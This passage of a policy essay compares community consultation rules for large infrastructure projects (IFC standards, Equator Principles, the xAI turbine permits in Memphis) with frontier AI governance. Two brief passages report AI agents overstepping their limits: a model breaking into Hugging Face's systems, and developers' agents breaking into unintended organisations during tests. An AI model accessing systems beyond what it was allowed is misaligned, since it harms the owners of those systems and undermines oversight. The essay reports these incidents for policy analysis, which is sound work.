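For a new project as large as the dam, the company has to carry out a full environmental and social impact assessment that examines alternatives where appropriate. Engineers and other specialists estimate, for instance, how the water flow will change and how many families will lose land. IFC requires the assessment to be accurate and objective, and can make the company hire outside experts. But the company normally commissions and pays for the work, and villagers can rarely check the water-flow estimates unless someone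 pays for them to have their own adviser.

Because the dam could do significant harm to communities, IFC requires informed consultation and participation, a longer process than ordinary consultation. Ordinary consultation lets people express their views and lets the company consider and answer them. The longer process has several rounds, and the company must build people's views into its decisions on matters that affect them directly. It may need to meet men and women separately. It then has to document what it did to reduce the harm and tell people how it considered their concerns.

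Suppose the villagers say that the proposed resettlement land floods every spring. The company could return with two other sites and soil tests for each, then change the plan again after hearing which one people prefer. IFC wants companies to avoid harm where they can, reduce what they cannot avoid, and compensate for the rest. The negotiation should therefore produce an action plan with deadlines, a budget and measurable results, and perhaps an agreement on sharing income from the electricity.

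IFC's examples of what people should influence are measures to reduce harm, the sharing of benefits and how the company carries out the project. They do not include whether to build the dam. Villagers can say they oppose the dam, but the process is better suited to improving a project than to stopping it.

Other lenders ask for something similar. According to Open Risk Manual's *Equator Principle 5*, the principle requires banks to make their clients show effective engagement on every Category A and B project, and to carry out informed consultation and participation where the possible harm to communities is significant. The World Bank's *Stakeholder Engagement and Information Disclosure* summarises ESS10, which requires borrowing governments to plan engagement for the whole life of a project, give people a chance to have their views taken into account, and run a complaints system.

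Negotiations often fail over benefits. In a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Watkins and colleagues examined 200 infrastructure projects in Latin America and the Caribbean that had met with conflict over four decades. According to Inclusive Development International, they found that a lack of benefits for local communities led to conflict in 84% of cases. A company can explain a dam clearly and listen politely, and still meet determined opposition if local people gain nothing from it.

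### When a community can refuse

Under IFC's seventh Performance Standard, Indigenous communities have a stronger right in some circumstances: free, prior and informed consent. The company must obtain it in four situations:

- the project would harm land, or natural resources on land, that the community traditionally owns or uses;
- it would move people off communally held land of this kind;
- it would significantly affect cultural heritage that is essential to the community's identity;
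- the company wants to make commercial use of the community's heritage or knowledge.

The power line in the example falls under the first of these if it would harm the hunting grounds. The two sides agree on a process and then negotiate in good faith, and the company has to document both the process and the agreement. It must deal with the community's own institutions, such as a council of elders, as well as with individual members, and give them enough time to decide in their own way. IFC acknowledges that this consent has no universally accepted definition. Under IFC's definition, a community can consent even if some members or groups explicitly object.

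The farmers whose villages the reservoir will flood do not have this right unless they are Indigenous. Non-Indigenous farmers can negotiate and claim compensation, but under this standard the company does not need their agreement. IFC makes this distinction because Indigenous peoples are often closely tied to particular land, and their economic, social and legal position often makes it harder for them to defend it. These are good reasons to protect them, though a farmer whose family has worked the same fields for generations may not see why her consent counts for less.

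The rule is also less absolute when a commercial bank applies it. Mondaq's *Proposed Changes To Equator Principles Enhance ESG Requirements For Project Debt* describes two drafts that the Equator banks put forward when they revised their principles in 2019. One required consent in all circumstances. The other required consultation with the goal of consent and, if people refused, left any remaining measures to the lender's discretion. First Peoples Worldwide, an Indigenous rights group, asked the banks to delete one option, which it considered an inadequate way of putting consent into practice, and to refer explicitly to the UN declaration on Indigenous rights.

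In the final text of Equator Principles IV, the banks required an independent consultant to assess the engagement with Indigenous peoples. Clifford Chance's *Equator Principles IV Finalised* (2019) notes that the consultant must also advise when it is uncertain whether those peoples have consented. Allens' *The wait is over* (2019) explains that if a project complies with local law but has no consent, the bank must decide whether this is a "justified deviation" from IFC's standard. Allens thinks the justification would have to be compelling and warns that going ahead could make the bank a target for activists. The community's refusal therefore puts pressure on the bank, but the bank still decides whether to lend.

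### The decision, complaints and monitoring

The government decides whether to permit the dam, and IFC's board decides whether to invest. In a Category A case such as this one, IFC must also be satisfied that the project has broad community support. It defines this as a collection of expressions of support from affected people or their recognised representatives, and support can be broad even if some individuals or groups object. The people consulted should then receive the decision and an account of what happened to their objections. Often they get only the decision. If a summary lists 300 comments and then announces the original plan, readers can't tell whether anyone considered the comments before rejecting them.

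The company also has to run a grievance procedure that costs nothing to use, protects people from retaliation and leaves them free to go to court. It should settle problems such as late compensation or walls cracked by blasting. If the company doesn't resolve a complaint, people can take it to an independent body at the World Bank Group. In June 2026, the Group's boards approved a merger of its three complaint bodies, including the Inspection Panel and IFC's Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, and promised not to weaken existing protections.

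In the same month, IFC's board rejected the Ombudsman's findings on loans in Cambodia. As the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026) recounts, the Ombudsman had investigated IFC's investments in six microfinance lenders and found that IFC had not properly assessed the risks to vulnerable borrowers. The 18 people who complained reported losing land and going short of food. IFC's managers argued that its standards covered what borrowers did with the loans, and that separate principles governed how lenders issued and collected them. The board declared there had been no breach of policy. It approved a plan to help the complainants, which the Ombudsman will monitor, but suspended similar microfinance cases and barred new ones.

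The Cambodian microfinance borrowers used the same complaints system that the villagers would use for a dam. Its investigators can find against IFC, but IFC's board can then decide that they are wrong. In the Philippines, communities affected by coal plants are still seeking a remedy through this system. IFC had invested in a bank that financed the plants, and sold its last shares in the bank in 2025.

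Monitoring lasts as long as the project does. The company must report to affected communities at least once a year on the issues that concern them and, for projects with significant impacts, pay outside experts to verify its data. It should also consider letting local people take part, for example by testing the river water. Equator banks also undergo an independent review, which Equator Principles describes as a check on a bank's procedures, roles and responsibilities, using a sample of its deals. A bank could pass such a review while a village affected by a project it financed was still waiting for its new well.

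Inclusive Development International points out that a lender has the most influence over a company before it pays out the loan. If the company later neglects its promises, the lender can threaten to use its contractual rights, but the affected communities are not parties to the loan and usually cannot enforce it. The group therefore wants agreements between companies and communities to be legally binding, and communities to be able to take companies to court or arbitration.

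### Whether it makes a difference

Conflict over projects can be expensive and deadly, which is a reason to consult people properly. Inclusive Development International collects several studies of it. A 2014 report for Harvard by Rachel Davis and Daniel Franks estimated that a delay at a major mine can cost up to $20 million a week, mostly in lost sales. Half of the 50 well-known mining conflicts they analysed led to a project blockage, and in more than a third at least one person died. Of the 200 projects in the Inter-American Development Bank's study, 81% suffered delays and 58% had documented cost overruns. The researchers identified poor early planning, including a failure to engage with communities, as the main cause of conflict.

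These figures show that conflict is expensive, but they show much less about how often consultation prevents it, because both studies selected projects that were already in conflict. To estimate the effect of consultation, a study would also need to include projects that went smoothly, some with careful consultation and some with hardly any. Companies may also consult most carefully where they expect the most trouble, which would make consultation look less effective than it is in a simple comparison.

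IFC's standards don't seem to guarantee peace either. Ganson and colleagues link IFC projects to an increase in armed conflict and deaths, especially in capital-intensive industries, whereas the Inter-American study suggested that international lenders might help to reduce conflict. Neither result separates the effect of consultation from the effects of everything else that comes with a large investment, such as money, land purchases and security guards.

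There is better evidence on what makes some consultations more useful than others. In *Democracy in Practice* (2002), Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford coded 239 published cases of public participation in American environmental decisions. They found that success depended more on the process, such as how responsive the agency was and how well people deliberated, than on the issue or how hostile the parties were beforehand. The sample probably isn't typical, because it includes only cases that somebody thought worth writing up. Still, the finding is encouraging, because an agency can change its own behaviour much more easily than a history of distrust.

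A Canadian inquiry in the 1970s shows how much a consultation can change if it starts early and has enough support. Companies wanted to build a gas pipeline from the Arctic through the Mackenzie Valley, where most residents were Indigenous and had unsettled land claims. The government appointed a judge, Thomas Berger, to examine the plans before it approved anything. He held hearings in 35 communities, heard from nearly 1,000 residents, and arranged public funding for groups to present their own evidence. In 1977, he recommended that no pipeline ever be built across the northern Yukon, and that construction in the valley wait ten years so that land claims could be settled.

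The companies did not get their pipeline, and Berger was only one of the reasons. Canada's energy regulator also rejected their proposal, and the government preferred a route further south. But the hearings had made land claims central to the decision. When companies revived the idea of a valley pipeline about 25 years later, Indigenous groups negotiated the right to own up to a third of it.

### The dispute over community support

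IFC is revising its standards for the first time since 2012. It originally expected to consult the public on the changes from April 2026 to March 2028 (IFC, 2025). By April 2026, it had set aside the months until September for internal drafting, and Bank Information Center's *What should IFC prioritize in its updated Sustainability Framework?* reported in August that staff were preparing a first draft. The changes will matter beyond IFC's own loans because more than 150 organisations, including commercial banks and export credit agencies, have adopted the Performance Standards or committed to applying them, according to Inclusive Development International.

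It is not entirely clear whether IFC has decided to write a separate standard on stakeholder engagement, as the World Bank already has. Inclusive Development International welcomed the decision, which it said IFC had shared at meetings in April 2026. But the slides that IFC (2026) prepared for civil society groups that month list the separate standard in a summary of what those groups had asked for. IFC's staff may have said more at the meetings than they put on the slides.

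The sharper disagreement is about broad community support. IFC now has to determine whether a project has it, but the Performance Standards do not require the company to obtain it. Inclusive Development International reviewed the 172 Category A projects IFC disclosed between January 2012 and October 2025. IFC had found broad support in 31 and was still assessing it in 17. For the other 124, it stated without explanation that the requirement did not apply. The campaigners say the 124 include mining and farming projects that almost certainly have serious effects on communities.

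They describe this as a total lack of adherence to the policy, which the numbers don't support. The 18% does not measure how many projects had local support, because IFC judged that it did not need to look for support in most of them. Some of those judgements may be right. But the three groups account for all 172 projects, so IFC did not report a single project where it looked for support and failed to find it. Perhaps IFC drops such projects before it discloses them. Without IFC's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the test ever stops a project.

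The campaigners want IFC to require companies to win and keep community support before it pays out any money. Companies would do this through early negotiation and agreements on design, harm and benefits. The campaigners also want the rule to cover Category B projects. Bank Information Center, which also campaigns on IFC's policies, makes a similar demand and adds that companies should report publicly how comments changed the design. According to Inclusive Development International, IFC replied that the campaigners had misunderstood the requirement, which applies to IFC and not to its clients, and that more guidance and transparency would meet their concerns. The group answers that it understands this limitation and objects to it.

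Lenders and their clients have more substantial reasons to hesitate. A company can control how well it consults people but not what they answer, and a rule that requires support would make its financing depend on their answers. Some people might hold out for more money, and rival leaders might each claim to speak for the valley. Sometimes the host government runs the consultation, and the company can take part only as far as officials permit. IFC often arrives after the company has chosen the site, so IFC might have to reject a project for mistakes that nobody can undo. The company could then borrow from a lender with weaker rules, and the villagers would lose access to IFC's complaints system.

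The campaigners reply that opposition costs companies far more than agreement. They quote Mark Cutifani, then head of the mining company Anglo American, who said in 2015 that fighting a local community might add 20% to a company's costs when a 1% solution had been available. His figures are illustrative, not measured, but they carry more weight coming from a mining executive than they would from a campaigner. They are a good reason to spend money on early negotiation. They do not settle whether a project should stop if negotiation fails, because a company that had spent the 1% and still been refused might reasonably prefer to pay the 20%.

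## How frontier AI harms differ from the local harms of a project

Elon Musk's company xAI needed a permit for the gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and local people could object before it got one, but it needed no permit for Grok, the AI model it trained there. The turbines and the model had the same owner and site, so Memphis is a good place to compare the local harms of a project with the harms of frontier AI.

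### A hearing about the turbines

The Colossus data centre began operating in June 2024, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents several of the project's opponents (*Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center*, 2025). The investigative newsroom ProPublica found that the public had no say in the opening. The building already had industrial zoning, and because xAI had not asked for tax incentives, no elected body had to review its plans. Some officials learned about the project from the news.

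xAI got much of its early electricity from gas turbines the size of lorry trailers, which emit smog-forming nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde, a carcinogen. In August 2024 the county had no permit application on file for the address, as the *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) points out. Officials said that turbines could run for up to 364 days without a permit. A lawyer at the law centre answered that no such exemption existed and that the 364 days were over anyway, Fortune (2025) reported.

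xAI then applied to run 15 permanent turbines. Aerial photographs that the law centre obtained in March 2025 showed 35 on the site, according to Memphis Flyer. The application brought a 30-day comment period, which federal rules required. Whether the law also required a hearing is less clear. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* describes it as a required part of the application, while Memphis Flyer reports that county commissioners passed a resolution for one.

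On 25 April 2025, hundreds of people filled a high school auditorium. Tri-State Defender (2025), a Memphis newspaper, describes residents singing civil rights hymns and speaking of relatives who had died of cancer in a district with steel mills, chemical plants and an oil refinery. When xAI's representative tried to read a statement, the crowd drowned him out, and he left before the public comments began. ProPublica calls this the community's only chance to hear from xAI in person. The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America (2025) also urged the county health department in writing to refuse the permit.

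Supporters could point out that the new turbines would emit nitrogen oxides at 2 parts per million, against a federal limit of 25, and that xAI had become the city's second-largest payer of property tax. Dries, in *Officials seeks public comment on xAI air permit*, quotes the health director, Michelle Taylor, as saying that a permit doesn't mean a project is healthy or in the public interest, only that the application meets the legal requirements for polluting.

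The department granted the permit on 2 July. According to Tri-State Defender, it said that xAI had met all applicable rules and that staff had carefully reviewed the comments, but ProPublica reports that it did not publicly explain its decision. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the local group Young, Gifted & Green appealed. In December, a county board voted six to one to end the appeal after a seven-hour meeting. Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI’s turbine use* (2025) gives the ground as "mootness", meaning no live dispute was left to decide. The consultation was late and limited by the standards for a dam, but residents had a date, a proposal they could read and an official who had to make a decision.

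The dispute has since spread to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI built a power plant for Colossus 2, its second Memphis data centre. CNA's *NAACP sues Musk's xAI, alleging illegal operation of gas turbines* reports that Mississippi regulators held one hearing in February 2026 after only a few days' notice. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that the permit board then met nearly three hours from Southaven and unanimously approved the plant. The permit allows 41 permanent turbines.

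In April the NAACP sued over xAI's temporary gas turbines in Mississippi, which were already running without permits. The state regulator had told xAI that turbines on trailers were mobile and therefore exempt. On 30 October, federal judge Debra Brown held that the plant was not a mobile source and let the case proceed (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The NAACP's pollution figures are still allegations. The court has yet to rule on a preliminary injunction (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). Brown had also refused to let the US Justice Department end the case. At the end of November the government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

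### No hearing about Grok

Neither these permits nor the agency powers that ProPublica identified covered what Grok could do. The Greater Memphis Chamber of Commerce had sent residents a mailer with the logos of nine agencies that it said oversaw the data centre, and ProPublica checked the claim. The federal Environmental Protection Agency and the county health department had clear authority over air quality. Two others said they had no authority over the facility. The remaining five mentioned matters such as fire safety, zoning and whistleblower complaints.

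American federal law did not require a licence to train or release a model. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable new models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not require them to hold a public hearing.

The health department would have asked the same questions whatever the turbines powered. If xAI had bought all its electricity from the grid, there might have been no hearing in Memphis.

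The Southaven lawsuit shows that the law firmly separates a model from its power supply. The Justice Department argued that shutting down the turbines would threaten national security. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official declared Grok one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that the judge did not consider those concerns relevant. The judge would presumably have responded the same way to a resident who objected that Grok was too dangerous to train.

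### Whom to ask

Project consultation begins with a list of affected communities. For the turbines, engineers could model how the pollution would spread, and people such as Marilyn Gooch, a retiree who lives less than two miles from Colossus, knew that they were exposed. Nobody can identify everyone exposed to harm from Grok in this way, because the harm depends on who uses the model, what they ask and which tools they connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, largely for this reason, and add that most organisations don't systematically list how people could misuse their systems. A developer can still contact the most likely victims, but it has to find another way to hear from everyone else.

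Borders cause problems when a government runs the hearing and makes the decision. Gas burned in Southaven, Mississippi, generates electricity that goes to Tennessee. Justin Pearson, a Tennessee state legislator, told the Mississippi hearing that the pollution would affect both sides of the state line (Tri-State Defender, 2026). He could speak, but the officials who made the decision answered to Mississippi voters.

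Under the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty whose parties are mostly European, a government considering a project likely to cause significant harm across a border must notify the neighbouring country and let its public comment. This is manageable for a power station near a border, but for a model that people can use or misuse anywhere, a government would have to notify almost every other government. Truthout reports that the Justice Department acknowledged that the military had used a version of Grok in operations in Iran, where people could not have attended a hearing in Memphis.

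When harm appears long after its cause, the delay mainly weakens the complaints procedure, which works only if the injured person can still find both the evidence and the company. This is already a problem with cancers linked to air pollution, which can take decades to appear. A model might also cause harm years after its release, for instance if it operates safely until someone gives it control of new equipment, and by then its developer may have closed or changed hands. xAI became part of SpaceX within about two years of opening Colossus. Nuclear operators commonly have to set money aside for dismantling their plants, and a similar fund for AI harms could at least outlast the developer.

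### What to negotiate

Once a company has found the people affected, it is supposed to agree with them on measures to reduce the harm and on compensation for whatever harm remains. Compensation works best when losses are steady and moderate enough for a company to budget for them. For example, a study cited in a statement by the NAACP estimated that xAI's proposed permanent turbines in Southaven would cause $30–44 million a year in health damage, spread over places as far away as Germantown and North Memphis. But a dangerous flaw in a model is present in every copy, so the losses could all come at once and exceed what any company could pay.

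The American nuclear industry partly covers very large losses by pooling them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at one plant costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, all reactor operators must contribute, up to a limit. A similar pool could help after a large cyberattack. For anything close to extinction, people can usefully negotiate only over how likely it is to happen.

Negotiation also requires people to know which company to negotiate with. A Memphis resident with asthma may not know whether xAI, the refinery or a steel mill caused an asthma attack. Clean air law largely avoids this question by regulating emissions from each chimney, so the NAACP can sue over missing permits without proving that a particular turbine made a particular person ill. AI has few comparable points where outsiders can inspect what comes from each company. When Hugging Face disclosed that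 a model had broken into its systems, it did not know whose model it was.

Courts have sometimes allowed claims from people who cannot show which company harmed them. In 1980, California's Supreme Court ruled on claims by women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that many companies sold and that harmed some of the daughters. The women often could not show whose pills their mothers had taken, so the court allowed them to claim from manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. But AI models, unlike the pills, are not interchangeable, and a developer with strong safeguards would object to paying for harm caused by a rival's weak ones.

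Other people's misuse limits what a developer can promise. xAI can promise to fit pollution controls to its turbines, but it can't promise that no customer will ever use Grok to plan a crime. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developer of a generative model knows more about, and has more influence over, its own design and deployment than deployment by others. A developer can still agree to make misuse harder, for example by checking customers who want access to dangerous abilities. The European Union already requires sellers of some ingredients for explosives to check suspicious purchases and certain buyers' credentials.

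Frontier AI risks are also harder to disclose. People can judge a proposal only if they know its dangers, but details of how a model could help someone make a pathogen might also help an attacker. Infrastructure has a milder version of this problem. American regulators have restricted access to some maps of the flooding a dam failure would cause, partly for fear of sabotage. In Memphis, the public learned how many turbines were on the site from aerial observation, although there was no such reason for secrecy. The usual compromise for sensitive information is to let trusted reviewers see everything and publish their conclusions. The people consulted then have to rely on the reviewers, so they need some say in choosing them.

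### What a decision can settle

A permit is useful only if the project remains roughly what the applicant described. xAI's turbine projects did not meet this condition well. The Memphis application covered 15 turbines while 35 stood on the site. In Southaven, the NAACP's complaint cited at least 27 in April, and regulators counted 69 by July. Models change more easily than power plants, because a developer can release several a year and alter each one afterwards with more training or new tools. The Memphis appeal ended almost eight months after the hearing, and in that time a developer might have released a successor to the model under review.

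When several projects are related, planners consult on the overall programme as well as on each project. European law requires a strategic environmental assessment for certain public plans, such as a transport plan that may lead to many separate roads. An AI developer could likewise consult on the abilities it intends to build over the next year and the conditions for releasing them, then consult again if it wants to go beyond what it proposed.

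Complaints and monitoring can change a decision after it is made if somebody can still stop the harm. xAI could switch off its turbines, and it told WREG, a local broadcaster, that it had decommissioned all the temporary ones at its first Memphis site. But in August 2025 the company published the weights of an older model, Grok 2.5, and people who downloaded them can keep using them whatever a court later decides. For releases like this, European rules on genetically modified organisms are a closer model than a building permit. They require public consultation on proposed releases and favour moving from the laboratory to small trials before wider use. For AI, that would mean giving a few outsiders controlled access well before publishing any weights.

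Finally, people may reject a project and still face the danger from a competitor. Allison-Hope and colleagues compare this to a company selling a fossil fuel asset to another company, which moves the climate risk without reducing it. Memphis officials had a similar worry about losing business. Gooch remembered the chamber's Bobby White saying that the city couldn't risk losing companies to Mississippi. But if xAI had taken its turbines farther away, her air would have been cleaner. Moving Grok to another state, or leaving the market to a rival, would not give her comparable protection from the risks of frontier AI.

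How much a refusal achieves depends on the kind of harm. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident. If one stops, the chance of at least one such catastrophe falls from 9.6% to 7.8%, a worthwhile reduction even though most of the danger remains. With misuse, a criminal needs only one suitable model, so refusing one of five similar models may achieve almost nothing. Common rules would help more, as they did when the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But a developer that excuses its work by saying its rivals would do it anyway should have to show that they would, and just as soon.

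### Carbon dioxide and nuclear waste

Much of this contrast depends on comparing AI with a project whose harms stay local. Governments hold consultations about coal power stations even though the carbon dioxide they emit warms the whole planet for centuries. It mixes with emissions from everywhere else, so the victims of a flood in Bangladesh cannot trace the flood to one power station. Closing one station may also lead another to burn more coal.

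Courts disagree about whether those consultations have to consider the distant harm. In 2024, the UK Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two for the campaigner Sarah Finch. It held that Surrey County Council should have assessed the emissions from burning the oil before it approved new wells, even though others would refine and burn it. A year later, the US Supreme Court held that regulators who approved a railway for crude oil in Utah did not have to assess the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

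The British ruling required Surrey's council to present the distant harm to the local public and the officials making the decision, but not to consult people in Bangladesh. A similar rule would be an easy improvement for AI, but the court's reasoning is hard to apply there. Someone was almost certain to burn the oil. A general-purpose model is more like the court's contrasting example, steel, which has so many possible uses that a factory's developer may be unable to assess them meaningfully.

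The people exposed to a frontier AI model do not all live in one place, so no town council can speak for them as it could for the site of a local project. Finnish law, for example, gives the municipality that would host a nuclear facility a veto, and in 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted to accept a permanent store for spent fuel. Some nuclear waste remains dangerous for more than 100,000 years, and the council could not ask future residents, but it could speak for the place where most of the danger would stay.

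AI harms can also be local. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can consult its own patients, and an employer can talk to the translators whose work it plans to automate. In these cases, ordinary project consultation needs little adaptation. Infrastructure planners already face distance, delay and uncertain victims, though they often handle these problems badly. It is harder to find a precedent for copying. A published model can be in thousands of places within a day, and no operator can shut it down.

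### How small risks add up

Supporters and residents at the Memphis hearing could both be right, because they were measuring different things. Supporters compared xAI's turbines with other turbines and found them very clean. Residents counted the turbines' emissions on top of pollution from the refinery, the steel mills and other sources in a county that the American Lung Association had given an F for ozone.

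AI developers have the same choice. They can assess a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from existing models and other tools. This is useful to know because withholding a model protects hardly anybody if criminals can already download another that gives them the same help. A related provision in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

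Suppose that the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is one in 1,000, and that a regulator approves any model that adds no more than one in 10,000 to it. If five developers each release four models a year, there will be 40 releases in two years. If each release added the full amount, the yearly chance would rise to five in 1,000, five times the original, even though every model met the limit. If the regulator instead let each model raise the current chance by 5%, the total increase could be even larger, because each release would raise the starting point for the next. After 40 releases, the chance could be seven times the original.

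People consulted about the fortieth model would hear, truthfully, that it made very little difference. Nobody would have asked them about the fivefold increase.

The total risk does not have to rise this way. Some releases may reduce it, because defenders can use new models to repair software. Several models that offer criminals the same help may also add less risk together than the sum of what each would add alone. But a regulator that looks only at the risk added by the latest model would miss a fall in the total as well as a rise.

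American clean air law has a better method for some pollutants. DeSoto County News reports that the Southaven plant needed review under the Prevention of Significant Deterioration rules. In areas that meet national air standards, these rules set a baseline and a maximum increase above it. Each new source uses up part of the same allowance, so a late applicant cannot treat all the earlier pollution as normal. An AI regulator could fix its baseline at a particular date and publish a running total, then consult the public on how high that total may go. Its measurements would be much poorer, because no instrument can measure the chance of a catastrophe as one can detect nitrogen oxides at a few parts per million.

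| Difference | Consequence for consultation | Nearest existing remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can identify everyone exposed | The list of affected communities is incomplete | Contact likely victims directly and choose others by lottery |
| Harm crosses many borders | The deciding government answers to only some of those exposed | Notice and comment across borders under the Espoo Convention |
| Harm may come years later | Complaints may come too late to find the evidence or the company | Money set aside in advance, as for dismantling nuclear plants |
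| Losses may be enormous and simultaneous | Compensation may be impossible | Insurance pools for large losses and limits on the chance of a catastrophe |
| Victims may not know whose model caused the harm | People don't know which company to question | Rules that apply before any injury, or payment by market share |
| Other people misuse the model | The developer cannot promise how they will behave | Customer checks, as for explosive ingredients |
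| Some evidence is dangerous to publish | People cannot examine the full case | Trusted reviewers who publish their conclusions |
| New models keep appearing | A single hearing soon goes out of date | Assessment of a whole programme, with new consultation if it changes |
| Nobody can recall published weights | Later objections cannot stop their use | Release in stages, as for genetically modified organisms |
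| Rivals may continue | Refusing one model may leave most of the danger | Common limits, as in the Montreal Protocol |
| Small added risks accumulate | People never get to discuss the total | A fixed baseline and shared allowance, as in clean air law |

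## When in a model's development consultation can still change the decision

Frontier AI has no equivalent to the single comment deadline that a planning authority can set for a dam, because a developer makes its important decisions one after another. Each decision leaves outsiders less to change. The developer sets thresholds, approves a large training run, uses the model internally, tests it with access to live computer systems, releases it, and keeps altering it after release.

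Laws and company policies already involve outsiders in some of these decisions. They require a good deal of disclosure, such as publishing test results, and some outside evaluation, in which independent specialists examine the model or its safeguards. They hardly ever require consultation, which people often confuse with the other two. An outside evaluator may discover that a model can break into a hospital's network, but she can't tell the developer how much risk the hospital would accept or how much warning it would need.

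### Before the model exists

A company that sets a threshold commits in advance to act when a model reaches a certain level of ability or risk. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for abilities such as hacking. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties safeguards to levels of ability.

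Koessler and colleagues describe how a company could derive those levels from a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm. The company first sets the highest probability it will accept for a particular harm. It then maps the ways a model could cause that harm and looks for the level of capability at which the probability would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. Aviation has limits of this kind. American regulators say that a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

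A company choosing the limit has to weigh possible harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and decide how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Engineers can inform these choices but have no special authority over them. A hospital may care much more than a software company about losing its computers for an hour. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. People consulted about AI thresholds could ask for similar protection.

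Before development begins, every decision is still open, including whether to build the model. The people exposed are all those whom the company's future models might harm. Ziosi and colleagues observe that risk planning, the first stage of risk management, determines which outsiders a company engages with and how much risk it will accept, so a group left out of planning may stay out later. But the rules mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and apply thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to justify the levels of risk they accept. Neither gives exposed people a right to comment before developers set these levels.

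The company next decides whether to start a large training run. Koessler and colleagues list this and release among the few decisions that could create much of the risk. During the run, outsiders face little direct danger unless somebody steals the model. But they could still influence how large the model will be, how well the company protects the weights, and what goes into the training data. For example, a biosecurity group might ask the company to leave out detailed papers on dangerous viruses, which is easier than trying to remove that knowledge from a finished model. Once the company has paid for the run, it also has a strong reason to use the resulting model.

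Regulators can learn about a training run before it ends, because developers plan their use of computing power in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ training operations, the level at which the law presumes that it could pose systemic risks. The notice is not a request for permission, and the developer does not have to notify the public. A regulator could use the notice to start a consultation.

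### Inside the company

When a developer begins to use a model internally, it decides how many employees and agents may run it, what they may connect it to and who watches them. These decisions are easy to change. The people exposed include anyone whose systems the agents can reach, and the company may be the only one who knows who they are. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would extend its safety reviews to some large internal deployments, but the company conducts these reviews itself.

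Tests with access to live systems need stricter treatment. A human security tester needs the owner's permission before attacking a computer system, and attacking without it is usually a crime. The AI Act applies a similar principle to some tests on people, so a company that tries out a hiring system on real applicants generally needs their informed consent. In both cases the tester knows whom the test will affect, but the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into in 2026 were not the intended targets, so no one had asked for their permission.

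Before a test, developers can still consult the organisations that their agents are most likely to reach by accident. The two sides could agree on a contact who answers at night, a way to recognise the test's traffic, and a rule for when to stop. The developer would not have to reveal which abilities the test measures. One standing agreement could cover many tests, which would be more useful to a software registry than a separate warning before each one. Consultation at this stage is probably the best chance for most of those exposed to get something specific changed, because the developer can still alter every setting and the organisations know their own systems.

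The law does little to help here. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but a report to the state does not warn the owner of the computer. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty on AI and human rights opened for signature in 2024, generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which an agent strays into a medical database might well qualify for that exception, but the treaty binds governments, so it would be up to them to act.

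### Release and afterwards

Before release, the developer chooses the safeguards, the first customers, the date and whether to publish the weights. It can still cancel the release, but by then it has spent the money, rivals are close, and customers may be waiting. A consultation is therefore more likely to change who gets the model first than whether anyone gets it. The decision to publish the weights deserves the most careful consultation of any release decision, because the developer cannot undo it.

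Lawmakers have concentrated on the point when a model is released. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for independent audits of large developers. Signatories of the EU Code give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and must usually let outside evaluators test it. In its framework, OpenAI promises outside testing where it considers such testing warranted and feasible.

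After release, a developer may give the model new tools, train it further, relax its safeguards or open it to more customers. Each change can expose people whom the original release did not. For example, a chatbot that could only write about a hospital's computers may later be able to log in to them. The developer can usually reverse such changes quickly, so it can consult people through a trial. A small group of customers gets the new tool, the people affected report what went wrong, and the company decides whether to continue. SB 53 requires a new report for a substantially modified model. The EU Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to regulators, the shortest of which is two days.

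Customers make many of the decisions after release. A bank may use a model to judge loan applications, and a city may use one to sort requests for housing. The EU came closest to requiring consultation on decisions like these.

### The duty that the EU dropped

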